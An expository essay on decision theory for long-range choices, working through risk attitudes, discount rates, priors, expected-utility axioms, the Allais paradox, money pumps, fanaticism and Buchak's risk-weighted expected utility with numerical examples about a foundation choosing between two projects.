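# Risk Attitudes, Time Discounting and Priors in Long-Range Decisions: What an Adviser Can Get Right and What Remains a Preference

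## Three settings behind every long-range recommendation

Long-range decisions are choices whose main effects arrive decades or centuries later. Governments face them when they choose a site for nuclear waste or a target for emissions. Charitable foundations face them when they weigh help for people alive now against work that might lower the chance of a distant catastrophe. Data help with such choices, but two advisers with the same data can still disagree about how much risk to accept (their risk attitude), how heavily to count benefits that come late (their discount rate), and which probabilities to start from when evidence is thin (their prior).

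The names and mathematics of these three settings come from decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices. The work goes back at least to 1738, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that a poor man may sensibly refuse a lottery ticket that a rich man should buy. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether an adviser can get a setting right, as one can get a sum right, or whether the settings are simply preferences of the person who wants the advice.

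### One choice, four calculations

Suppose a foundation has money for one of two projects. Project A will certainly produce 100 units of benefit in 10 years. Project B has a 10% chance of producing 5,000 units in 100 years and a 90% chance of producing nothing. A unit could be a year of healthy life, but the arithmetic is the same for any unit. The foundation is the principal, the person or body the adviser acts for.

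The simplest adviser compares expected values. A project's expected value is the sum of its possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. A's is 100 and B's is 0.10 × 5,000 + 0.90 × 0 = 500, so the adviser recommends B. An adviser who ranks gambles by expected value alone is risk-neutral, and this one also counts a unit in 100 years as equal to a unit in 10. Changing just one of the three settings can reverse the recommendation.

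| What the adviser assumes | Project A | Project B | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no discounting, 10% chance for B | 100 | 500 | B |
| The same, but discounting at 2% a year | 82 | 69 | A |
| The same, but a 1% chance for B | 100 | 50 | A |
| The same, but utility equal to the square root of benefit | 10 | 7.1 | A |

The discount rate is the yearly rate at which the weight on later benefits falls. At a rate r, the adviser multiplies a benefit that arrives in t years by a discount factor of 1/(1 + r)^t. At 2%, the factor is 0.82 for a delay of 10 years and 0.138 for a delay of 100, so A's 100 becomes 82 and B's 500 becomes 69, and the adviser recommends A. The two projects tie at about 1.8%, and at 1.5% the adviser recommends B, by 113 to 86. A difference of half a percentage point, which would hardly matter to a ten-year budget, changes the recommendation here. People discount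 for different reasons, such as expecting later generations to be richer or preferring to have things sooner, and economists use the Ramsey rule to separate these reasons.

The 10% is more awkward, since nobody has run project B before and the number has to come from somewhere. A prior is the probability that someone holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. An adviser whose prior for B is 1% values it at 50 units and recommends A; the tie is at 2%. Evidence then moves the prior by Bayes' rule. If S is the event that B would succeed and E is a piece of evidence,

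P(S | E) = P(E | S) × P(S) / P(E).

In words, the probability of success given the evidence equals the probability of seeing that evidence if B would succeed, times the prior, divided by the overall probability of seeing it. Suppose the foundation pays for a pilot and it goes well. Such pilots go well 60% of the time when the full project would succeed and 40% of the time when it would fail. The adviser who began at 10% moves to 0.06/0.42, or about 14%, and the adviser who began at 1% moves to about 1.5%. They now value B at 714 and 75 units, so they still give opposite advice. A more informative pilot, with rates of 80% and 20%, would raise their estimates to 31% and 3.9%. Both would then recommend B, although one would still think success about eight times as likely as the other.

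So good evidence can bring people with different priors to the same choice while they still disagree about the probability. But pilots as informative as the 80/20 one are rare for a project that pays out in a century, so the recommendation depends mostly on the prior. Some advisers would decline to give a single probability. If they can say only that the chance lies between 1% and 10%, B is worth anywhere from 50 to 500 units, and comparing it with A's 100 doesn't settle which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in the entry on rivals to expected utility theory, lists such imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the four main challenges to the theory.

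Expected utility is calculated like expected value, except that the adviser first converts each amount into a utility, a number for how much the outcome is worth to the agent, then multiplies by the probabilities and adds up. In the notation of the earlier entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, with X standing for any act and o for its possible outcomes, EU(X) = Σ P_X(o) × U(o). If utility is just the number of units, expected utility equals expected value. If it is the square root of the number of units, A's utility is 10 and B's expected utility is 0.10 × 70.7 = 7.1. An agent whose utility function flattens out in this way is risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value.

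The usual measure of risk aversion is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble. Project B's expected utility is about 7.1, the square root of 50, so this agent finds B as good as a guaranteed 50 units, a tenth of its expected value, and prefers A's guaranteed 100. The square root is a power of 0.5, but if utility is benefit raised to any power below about 0.59, the agent still prefers A.

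The standard method for finding these utility numbers is due to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holiday destinations. If someone is indifferent between a trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up that person's utility scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. For the two projects, the method is to ask the foundation what chance of 5,000 units, with nothing otherwise, would be exactly as good as a sure 100. A risk-neutral foundation answers 2%, and one with square-root utility answers 14%. The two foundations disagree about the projects only because Project B's 10% chance lies between their answers.

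The order of the outcomes is therefore not enough to decide between options. Both foundations agree that 5,000 is better than 100 and 100 better than nothing. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility makes the same point with an umbrella. With a 60% chance of rain, someone who rates being dry but encumbered at 5, wet at 0, and dry and free at 10 should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the ratings are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but the person should leave the umbrella at home, because leaving it now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4.

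Bernoulli argued that utility flattens out because money and other goods matter less the more one already has. In his example, a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. Under square-root utility, a man whose entire fortune is 9,000 ducats should refuse it, since keeping the money has a utility of 94.9 and buying the ticket has an expected utility of 70.7. A man with a million ducats should buy it. This reasoning is hard to apply to project B. If the units are years of healthy life for 5,000 different people, the last person's year is worth as much to that person as the first person's was to them. Anyone who still wants to treat B cautiously needs another reason. One proposal, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the utilities unchanged and represents caution with a separate function.

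The settings also compound. For a risk-neutral adviser, B still wins by 185 to 91 if the discount rate rises from zero to 1%, and by 200 to 100 if the rate stays at zero but the chance of success falls to 4%. With both changes, A wins by 91 to 74. An adviser who tests each assumption separately and finds that none changes the recommendation can therefore miss that changing them together does.

### What would make a setting right

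Whether the foundation is mistaken to pick A because it discounts at 2% depends on whether its discount rate reflects a capability or a preference. A capability, such as long division or forecasting rain, has a standard of success that doesn't depend on what the agent wants. Preferences have no such standard, so it isn't a mistake to like tea more than coffee. Someone who prefers tea but keeps ordering coffee may still be making a mistake.

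Arguments that a risk attitude, a discount rate or a prior can be correct generally rely on consistency, long-run results or agreement with fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory's standard as consistency among an agent's beliefs, desires and choices, leaving aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. This standard rules out some preferences. Someone who prefers project A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the project they started with, minus the fees. But consistency cannot settle the choice between the four advisers in the table, because each has coherent preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that anyone who meets certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility for some utility function, but it does not determine which function that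 should be. Whether even the demand to maximise expected utility is too strong is a separate dispute.

Long-run results look like a more promising way to get actual numbers. A foundation large enough to back a thousand separate projects like B would see about 100 succeed, for a total near 500,000 units, against 100,000 from a thousand projects like A. The B portfolio would do worse only if fewer than 20 succeeded, which practically never happens. By the law of large numbers, the average result over many independent trials is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value. Even the cautious foundation would prefer the B portfolio if it applied its square root to the total benefit, since B would score about 707 and A 316.

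The argument weakens as the number of projects falls. The chance that none succeeds is 35% with ten projects like B and 90% with one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility lists this among the standard objections, using careers and marriages as examples. People make such choices once or a few times, and it isn't clear why a fact about endless repetition should govern them. The entry also notes that the argument needs the trials to be independent. Century-long projects probably aren't, since one war or collapse could ruin them all. This objection seems more damaging for long-range decisions, because funding more projects doesn't remove a risk they all share.

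Of the three settings, the prior is the easiest to check against facts. If records showed that 10 of 100 comparable projects had succeeded, 10% would be a better estimate than 1%. When a project has no comparable cases, whether one prior is better than another depends on what a probability is. Decision theorists have interpreted probabilities as an individual's degrees of belief, as objective chances in the world, and as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The mathematics of expected utility works equally well with all three. If probabilities are only degrees of belief, an adviser who starts at 1% breaks no rule as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. But that adviser may be unreasonable, long before anyone learns how B turned out, if probabilities are what the evidence warrants.

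People also disagree about whether someone can be wrong about utility. Most contemporary decision theorists treat it as a measure of what the agent prefers, so there is little the foundation could get wrong. The philosopher John Broome instead takes it to measure which outcomes are objectively better, so a foundation could misjudge what 5,000 units are worth. The discount rate seems to combine fact and preference. Part of it may represent the chance that the beneficiaries will no longer exist in 100 years, which is a fact about the world even if nobody knows it, and part may be plain impatience.

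A halfway position is that a setting can be right or wrong relative to a task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method for testing AI models. Under the usual statistical model of a test, the probability of success rises with capability and never falls. For propensities, meaning systematic tendencies in behaviour, the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success peaks inside an "ideal band" and is less likely on either side. Its example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless agent takes the $500 gamble, an over-cautious one takes the $10, and both fail. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is correct if expected value is the standard. But an agent whose utility is the square root of the prize scores the options at 3.2,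 2.7 and 0.2, so it takes the $10 and fails, even though it acts consistently on its own utilities. The band describes who passes, but its location depends on the goal that the testers assumed.

AI researchers care about the distinction because feedback may correct a system's capabilities without correcting its preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "reality hits back" when a system holds a wrong belief, since its predictions fail and training adjusts it, but that nothing comparable corrects a utility function that fits the training cases and goes astray elsewhere. Nate Soares argued in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022) that many kinds of training lead a system toward competence but leave its goal undetermined. Others hold that good values will spread to new situations more readily than skills do, and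 *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, traces the disagreement partly to how much human supervision each side assumes. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a very capable AI adviser could make excellent forecasts and still have whatever risk attitude its training happened to leave in it. Its prior is harder to classify, because a prior is a belief that feedback could in principle correct, but project B would take a hundred years to provide evidence that it was a bad one.

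## The view that rationality requires expected utility

Many decision theorists think the only rational way to rank gambles is by expected utility. On this view, someone who ranks them differently is making a mistake, even if the ranking reflects how they feel about risk. The argument starts from four conditions on an agent's preferences, called axioms. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends all four as requirements of rationality.

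Completeness requires that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, then mixing both with the same chance of some third thing doesn't reverse or erase the preference. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, the agent also ranks some gamble between X and Z above Y and another below it. In Gustafsson's example, a person breaks continuity by preferring two candy bars to one but refusing any chance of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

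Independence is the most disputed axiom. Gustafsson's *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* begins its case for the axiom with a coin toss that decides whether you get a trip to Freedonia or Sylvania. If the Freedonia trip also came with some spending money, the gamble should be better, because one outcome has improved and everything else is the same.

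The four axioms are the consistency conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so an agent who satisfies them all ranks gambles by expected utility. The agent's choices fix the utility function except for its zero and its unit, which are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that an agent who violates any of the axioms cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. But the theorem doesn't prove that anyone ought to obey the axioms, so the view needs a separate argument for that.

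The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are known, as they are at a roulette table but not for project B. Leonard Savage, a statistician, removed this assumption in 1954. His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle: if two acts would have the same result in some event, the preference between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. Suppose two grants would both achieve nothing if a war broke out. The choice between them should depend on what each achieves in peacetime, and it should stay the same if both would achieve 100 units in a war instead. Savage proved that an agent who satisfies this and his other axioms chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities as well as a utility function. On this view, a rational foundation has a prior for project B, but the axioms don't determine whether it is 10% or 1%.

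### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many sensible people break the independence axiom. The table shows the choices as draws from 100 numbered tickets.

| Lottery | 1 ticket | 10 tickets | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| L2 | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| L3 | $1M | $1M | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5M | nothing |

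Between L1 and L2, many people take L1, the guaranteed $1M. Between L3 and L4, many of the same people take L4, since a 10% chance of $5M seems better than an 11% chance of $1M. Each answer is reasonable enough by itself. A risk-neutral agent would take L2 and L4, because L2 has an expected value of $1.39M compared with $1M for L1, and L4 has an expected value of $500,000 compared with $110,000 for L3.

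It is tempting to put the common answers down to ordinary risk aversion, but no utility function produces them. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5M, $1M and nothing. An expected-utility maximiser prefers L1 to L2 only if

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0). The same agent prefers L4 to L3 only if

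0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1). The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

The table also shows which axiom fails. The 89 tickets pay the same in both lotteries of each choice, $1M in the first and nothing in the second. If you ignore them, both choices are between a sure $1M and a 10-in-11 chance of $5M. The sure-thing principle requires the agent to ignore them, as does independence when the probabilities are known. Defenders of the common answers reply that the 89 tickets matter because, in the first choice, they make the million certain. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for this by giving the worst outcomes extra weight.

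### Paying for what one could have kept

The main argument that the common answers are irrational follows the agent through a series of choices. Suppose the draw happens in two stages. There is an 89% chance that the agent gets a fixed result, and otherwise the agent picks between a sure $1M and a 10-in-11 chance of $5M. An agent with the common answers plans to take the sure million if the fixed result is $1M, but to gamble if it is nothing. However, the agent only gets to pick if the fixed result doesn't come up, and then the options are the same in both cases. An agent who picks the same way both times will abandon one of the plans.

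The economist Peter Hammond turned this into a general argument in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) and developed it further in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022). He models decisions as branching trees and assumes that an agent behaves in the remaining part of a tree as they would if that part were the whole tree. Independence and a version of the sure-thing principle both follow from this assumption.

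Gustafsson adds a penalty in the form of a money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something they could have kept for free. His version for the Allais answers works as follows, with dollar fees added here for illustration.

1. The agent holds a ticket that depends on a coin toss. Heads gives them L3 and tails gives them L2.
2. After the toss, a dealer will offer to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $200. An agent with the common answers accepts either swap, provided the fee is small enough.
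3. The agent can see this coming. Keeping the ticket therefore means ending up with L4 after heads or L1 after tails, and $200 poorer. The overall odds are the same as those of the original ticket: 50% for $1M, 5% for $5M and 45% for nothing.
4. Before the toss, the dealer offers to cancel the later offers for $100. The agent accepts, because losing $100 is better than losing $200 at the same odds.

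The agent has paid $100 for a ticket that they could have kept by refusing every offer. The dealer knows nothing that the agent doesn't, and the agent has planned ahead correctly at each step. An expected-utility maximiser avoids the trap, because if they prefer L1 to L2 they also prefer L3 to L4, and would refuse the swap after heads.

The same series of offers can be used against people with a pattern of preferences that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think the probability of black is below one third, and the second that they think it is above. No single prior fits both, so if Gustafsson is right, the money pump counts against some ways of acting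 on imprecise probabilities as well as the Allais answers.

Critics mostly deny the premise Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, on which whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still be reached from that point. Edward McClennen, for example, defended resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and sticks to it. A resolute agent would plan to refuse all the dealer's offers, and after heads would keep L3 even though L4 looks better at that moment.

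Gustafsson's replies depend on what sticking to a plan involves. If the agent still prefers L4 after heads and refuses it anyway, they are choosing against their own preferences, which seems irrational in itself. If they change their preferences to fit the plan, they have given up the preferences they were defending. If making the plan removes their ability to accept the swap, they had an extra option at the start that the example left out. The agent might instead care about keeping to the plan, or about not being money-pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, because by that point the chance to keep the ticket for free is a sunk cost.

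This last reply is the least secure because it rests on a view about what people may reasonably care about, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal theory. In an example from the economist Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. Gustafsson accepts that she may be rational, because getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. A defender of the Allais answers could likewise say that getting nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than getting nothing through ordinary bad luck. If so, the common answers don't break independence. So part of the dispute is about whether such regret is reasonable to care about, and the money pump can't settle that.

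The argument also assumes that a preference is irrational everywhere if some possible series of offers would exploit it, even for a foundation that will never meet a dealer who makes them. This seems fair if the dealer only exposes a conflict already in the preferences. Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump against violations of continuity. An agent who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed fee to remove a risk of death, however small. But the fee buys a little safety, and he grants that the principle this payment violates may be less compelling than the one against paying for nothing.

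Some critics see no reason to give independence a special status. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial and independence as the one that expected utility mostly depends on. Completeness is also open to doubt, since an adviser who can say only that project B's chance lies between 1% and 10% may have no settled preference between B and project A.

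### How much is left to taste

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that either the risk-neutral foundation or the one with square-root utility is irrational, because both satisfy all the axioms. How sharply a person's utility for money flattens depends on how much they value further wealth, and someone with expensive plans may value a second million nearly as much as the first. Some economists favour logarithmic utility because it makes wealth grow fastest over repeated bets, but that argument is separate from the axioms. So on this view a person's risk aversion about money is partly a matter of taste, although the way they combine utilities with probabilities is not.

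However, there is less room for taste than there seems. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem about people who turn down small favourable bets, and explained it with examples in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000). The theorem assumes only that they maximise expected utility and that their utility rises with wealth but never at an increasing rate. All the bets in this table are 50-50.

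| A person who, at any level of wealth, refuses to risk | must also refuse to risk |
|---|---|
| $100 to gain $101 | $10,000 to gain any sum |
| $100 to gain $105 | $2,000 to gain any sum |
| $100 to gain $110 | $1,000 to gain any sum |
| $1,000 to gain $1,050 | $20,000 to gain any sum |

Many people would refuse the bets on the left, but hardly anyone would refuse a 50-50 bet to win a billion dollars or lose $1,000.

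Rabin shows why with a 50–50 bet to lose $10 or gain $11. If a person refuses it, the next $11 are worth no more to them than the last $10, so on average each of the next 11 dollars is worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 10. Since an extra dollar never becomes more valuable as wealth rises, the eleventh dollar above current wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth dollar below it. If the person would also refuse the bet when $21 richer, the same reasoning shows that a dollar $32 above the starting point is worth at most 100/121, or about five sixths, as much as that tenth dollar below. If they would keep refusing at each further $21, a dollar is worth less than 2% as much by the time they are $900 richer. Rabin notes that the true decline is faster still. When the value of extra dollars shrinks at this rate, even an infinite gain adds only a limited amount of utility,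 and a moderate loss can outweigh it.

The person doesn't need to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. If they refuse a 50-50 bet that loses $100 or gains $105 whenever they have less than $350,000, then at $340,000 they must also refuse a 50-50 bet that loses $4,000 or gains $635,670.

Rabin also discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down a 50-50 chance to lose $100 or gain $200. An expected-utility maximiser who would refuse that bet over a wide enough range of wealth must also refuse a hundred of them together. The hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000 and about a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing any money. Samuelson thought that people who liked the hundred bets were wrongly treating tiny probabilities as zero. Rabin answers, more convincingly, that a probability this small really is negligible when the possible losses are so limited.

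Flattening utility therefore can't explain caution about small bets. A better explanation is loss aversion, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified in 1979: people judge gains and losses relative to their current position, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. Some economists object that the theorem only applies if utility depends on total wealth. Others reply that making it depend on gains and losses already gives up a central part of the standard theory. The advice is much the same either way. A foundation with an endowment of many millions can't defend turning down a favourable $10,000 grant because it might fail by saying that money matters less to it as it gets richer. Someone who holds that rationality requires expected utility should tell the foundation to be nearly risk-neutral about grants of that size.

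### Tiny chances of vast benefits

The view has its most uncomfortable consequences when the stakes are very large. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a given sure benefit, however small the chance of winning. For example, a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units has an expected value of 1,000 units, so a risk-neutral foundation prefers it to project A's guaranteed 100. A foundation with square-root utility would reject this project, but not one with a large enough prize. Philosophers call this pattern of choice fanaticism. It comes up more often in long-range decisions because the number of future people could be enormous.

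Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* uses a story to show that the problem is hard to avoid. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

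Any way of ranking the tickets must do one of three things. It can rank the last ticket above the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. It can reject one of the swaps, which they call timid, because it means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. Or it can approve every swap and still rank the first ticket above the last, which breaks transitivity. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday versions of the first two. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark for a party because you have a lottery ticket, and timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might hit you on the way to the shop.

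The four axioms rule out the intransitive ranking but allow both of the others. An agent whose utility has an upper limit satisfies all the axioms and will eventually refuse one of the devil's swaps. Suppose a total of x units of benefit has a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. This agent prefers a sure 99,000 units, with a utility of 0.99, to a 98.9% chance of any amount. Some philosophers propose rounding very small probabilities down to zero instead. But then one of the devil's swaps lowers the probability from just above the cutoff to just below it, and the agent has to refuse that swap however large the prize.

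Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that avoiding recklessness is worse than accepting it. Suppose that some probability is so small that no prize at that probability is better than a modest sure benefit. Then if the probability falls from 100% to that level in very small steps, at some step no increase in the prize will make up for the drop. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives an example in which, if multiplying every benefit by the same number shouldn't change a ranking, the agent must sometimes prefer a benefit of 0.0000001 to a vast benefit whose probability is only very slightly lower. An agent can avoid this by letting rankings depend on scale, but will then rank gambles with the same structure in different ways.

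Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. The capped utility function shows how this can happen. If the world contains no other benefits, project A has a utility of 100/1,100, or 0.091, and project B has an expected utility of 0.10 × 5,000/6,000, or 0.083, so the agent chooses A. Suppose instead that people in ancient Egypt had already enjoyed 10,000 units. A's utility is then 10,100/11,100, or 0.9099, and B's expected utility is 0.10 × 15,000/16,000 + 0.90 × 10,000/11,000, or 0.9119, so the agent should switch to B. It seems absurd that the foundation would have to research ancient Egypt before making a grant. An agent could avoid this particular result by counting only the benefits their own choices produce, but that would be hard to justify if the aim is to make the world better, since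 a benefit isn't worth less because someone else produced it.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, similarly concludes that the intuition against fanaticism, though attractive, can't be satisfied in full generality. These arguments show that timidity has unwelcome consequences, but recklessness is still hard to accept. Suppose a fundraiser describes a project that might create 10^30 units. A risk-neutral foundation should prefer it to project A unless its probability of success is below 10^-28, and no evidence the foundation could collect would show whether the probability is that low. The decision would depend entirely on the prior, and nobody has practice choosing prior probabilities that small.

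The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the deathbed story in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024). He thinks that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people can sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is a reasonable response for someone on their deathbed, but it is less helpful to an adviser on long-range decisions, who meets huge values all the time and would still need some way to tell which recommendations to trust.

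## Risk attitude as a permissible preference

Expected utility theory can explain a foundation's preference for project A's sure 100 units over a 10% chance of 5,000 only by how much the foundation values the outcomes. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that two people can agree about how good and how likely every outcome is, and still rationally disagree about how much of a chance at the best outcome to give up for a better worst case. On her view, a risk attitude is a separate part of a decision, alongside utilities and probabilities, and agents may have whichever one they like within broad limits.

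*Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) illustrates this with a choice between a risky start-up and a dull but stable job. The stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up has a 20% chance of failure (utility 1), a 50% chance of matching the stable job (4), a 29% chance of doing very well (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser should narrowly prefer it.

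Buchak reaches the same 4.01 by starting from the worst outcome and adding the possible improvements. The worker gets at least 1 for sure, has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a final 1. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) keeps this sum but passes each probability through a risk function r. With the outcomes ordered from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ,

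REU = u₁ + Σ r(P(at least uᵢ)) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 2 to n.

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent uses r(p) = p², which turns the 80% into 64% and the 30% into 9%. The start-up is then worth 3.10, so the worker should take the stable job. A more adventurous worker with r(p) = √p values the start-up at 4.88 and should join it.

Under r(p) = p², a gamble is worth the average of the worse result from two independent tries. For a 50-50 chance of 0 or 100, both tries pay 100 a quarter of the time, so the gamble is worth 25.

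A foundation with this risk function values project B at 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, so it chooses A. Square-root utility also gave 50, and the two approaches give the same value for any gamble with one prize and otherwise nothing. Their values differ if the foundation is already sure of 10,000 units from other work. B then adds about 455 units under square-root utility, so the foundation would choose B, but still only 50 under Buchak's rule, so it would choose A. Her rule can therefore represent caution about years of healthy life without implying that the last person's year matters less than the first person's.

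It also produces the common Allais answers, L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. If nothing, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the sure million (L1) is worth 1 and L2 is worth 0.990, while L4 is worth 0.020 and L3 only 0.0121. The preference switches because of the one ticket that pays nothing in L2 and L4 but $1M in L1 and L3. Expected utility always gives that ticket a weight of 1%. With r(p) = p², it gets 1.99% when it is the only ticket that could pay nothing, and 0.21% when 89 other tickets pay nothing either way.

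Rabin's theorem doesn't apply either, because caution no longer depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars refuses to risk $100 on a coin toss for a gain of less than $300, or $10,000 for less than $30,000, but accepts either bet for any larger gain.

### Whether the caution is a mistake

Buchak proves a representation theorem like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but with weaker axioms. An agent who satisfies these axioms acts as if maximising risk-weighted expected utility, and the agent's choices determine a single risk function. This makes a risk attitude as well defined as a utility function, but doesn't show that a cautious risk attitude is reasonable.

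For that, Buchak relies partly on how people respond to arguments. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), she describes a 1968 study by the decision researcher Kenneth MacCrimmon, who asked people to make the Allais choices and then say which of two prepared arguments was more logical. About 40% made the common choices. In one experiment, 80% of people judged the argument for those choices more logical, and in another, 50% did. She adds that people tend to abandon intransitive preferences after hearing the case against them, but often keep the Allais preferences.

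The philosopher James Joyce thinks the Allais choices come from a mix of loss aversion and shifting ideas of what counts as the status quo, both of which he and Buchak regard as irrational. A 2003 study with health outcomes tried to distinguish explanations like his from ones like Buchak's. Of its 38 participants, 14 gave the common answers, but only seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed them. Some people seem to reason as Buchak describes, but seven explanations are too few to show how many.

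### Offers that arrive one at a time

Joyce also argues that a risk-weighted agent will pass up a sure gain. His example is Jacob, who has r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars. One bookie offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. A second bookie offers to buy the same ticket from him for 50 cents. Jacob will pay at most 9 cents for the ticket. If he sold a ticket he didn't own, he would face a 30% chance of having to pay out $1, and he wants at least 51 cents for that. He therefore turns down both offers, although accepting both would earn him 40 cents for certain.

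Buchak replies that Jacob should consider the offers together. If he knows that both are coming, he should compare four plans: buying only, selling only, doing both and doing neither. Doing both is best, so he buys the ticket as the first step. If he doesn't know about the second bookie, he may miss the 40 cents, but he never knowingly turns down a sure gain. She points out that expected-utility maximisers also have to plan ahead.

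This seems a good answer to Joyce, but it requires the agent to stick to plans, which defenders of the money-pump argument reject. It also means that a gamble's value to a risk-weighted agent depends on which other gambles the agent holds or expects. An adviser therefore can't apply the foundation's risk function to project B without knowing what else the foundation will do.

### When gambles add up

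Johanna Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* turns this into an objection. People face risky choices all their lives. If Jacob has to consider the second bookie, a person offered one small bet should consider all the bets still to come.

Thoma uses the bet that Samuelson's colleague refused, a 50-50 chance to lose $100 or gain $200. For an agent with the risk function r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, one such bet is worth −$25, two together are worth −$12.50, three are worth about $9, and a hundred are worth more than $4,000. An agent who expects to be offered at least three should therefore plan to accept them all. But caution about single small gambles was much of the reason to want an alternative to expected utility. Thoma allows that the agent could consider each bet separately, but then the advice would depend on how the agent grouped their choices, and the risk function would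 no longer describe a steady attitude.

The same thing happens with the foundation's grants. One project like B is worth 50 units under r(p) = p², half as much as A. Three independent projects like B are worth 371 together, compared with 300 for three like A, so a foundation that expects to make three such grants should choose B each time. But if one war would ruin all three, they are worth only 150, and A is still better.

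Wilkinson proves in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that, with enough repetitions, a risk-weighted agent will choose the option with the higher expected value, as long as the risk function has no jumps. But no one lives long enough to repeat every choice that often. In one of his examples, a $50 donation either cures one person of blindness for certain or funds lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. He reports that 11 repetitions are enough to make lobbying better under r(p) = p², but this appears to be a slip. Eleven lobbying donations have only about a 10% chance of curing anyone, so their risk-weighted value is about 1.1 cures, far below the 11 certain cures. The number needed is about 320,000, which makes his case against Thoma stronger. Project B needs only three repetitions because its expected value is five times A's, while the lobbying's is only 1% higher than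 that of the certain cure.

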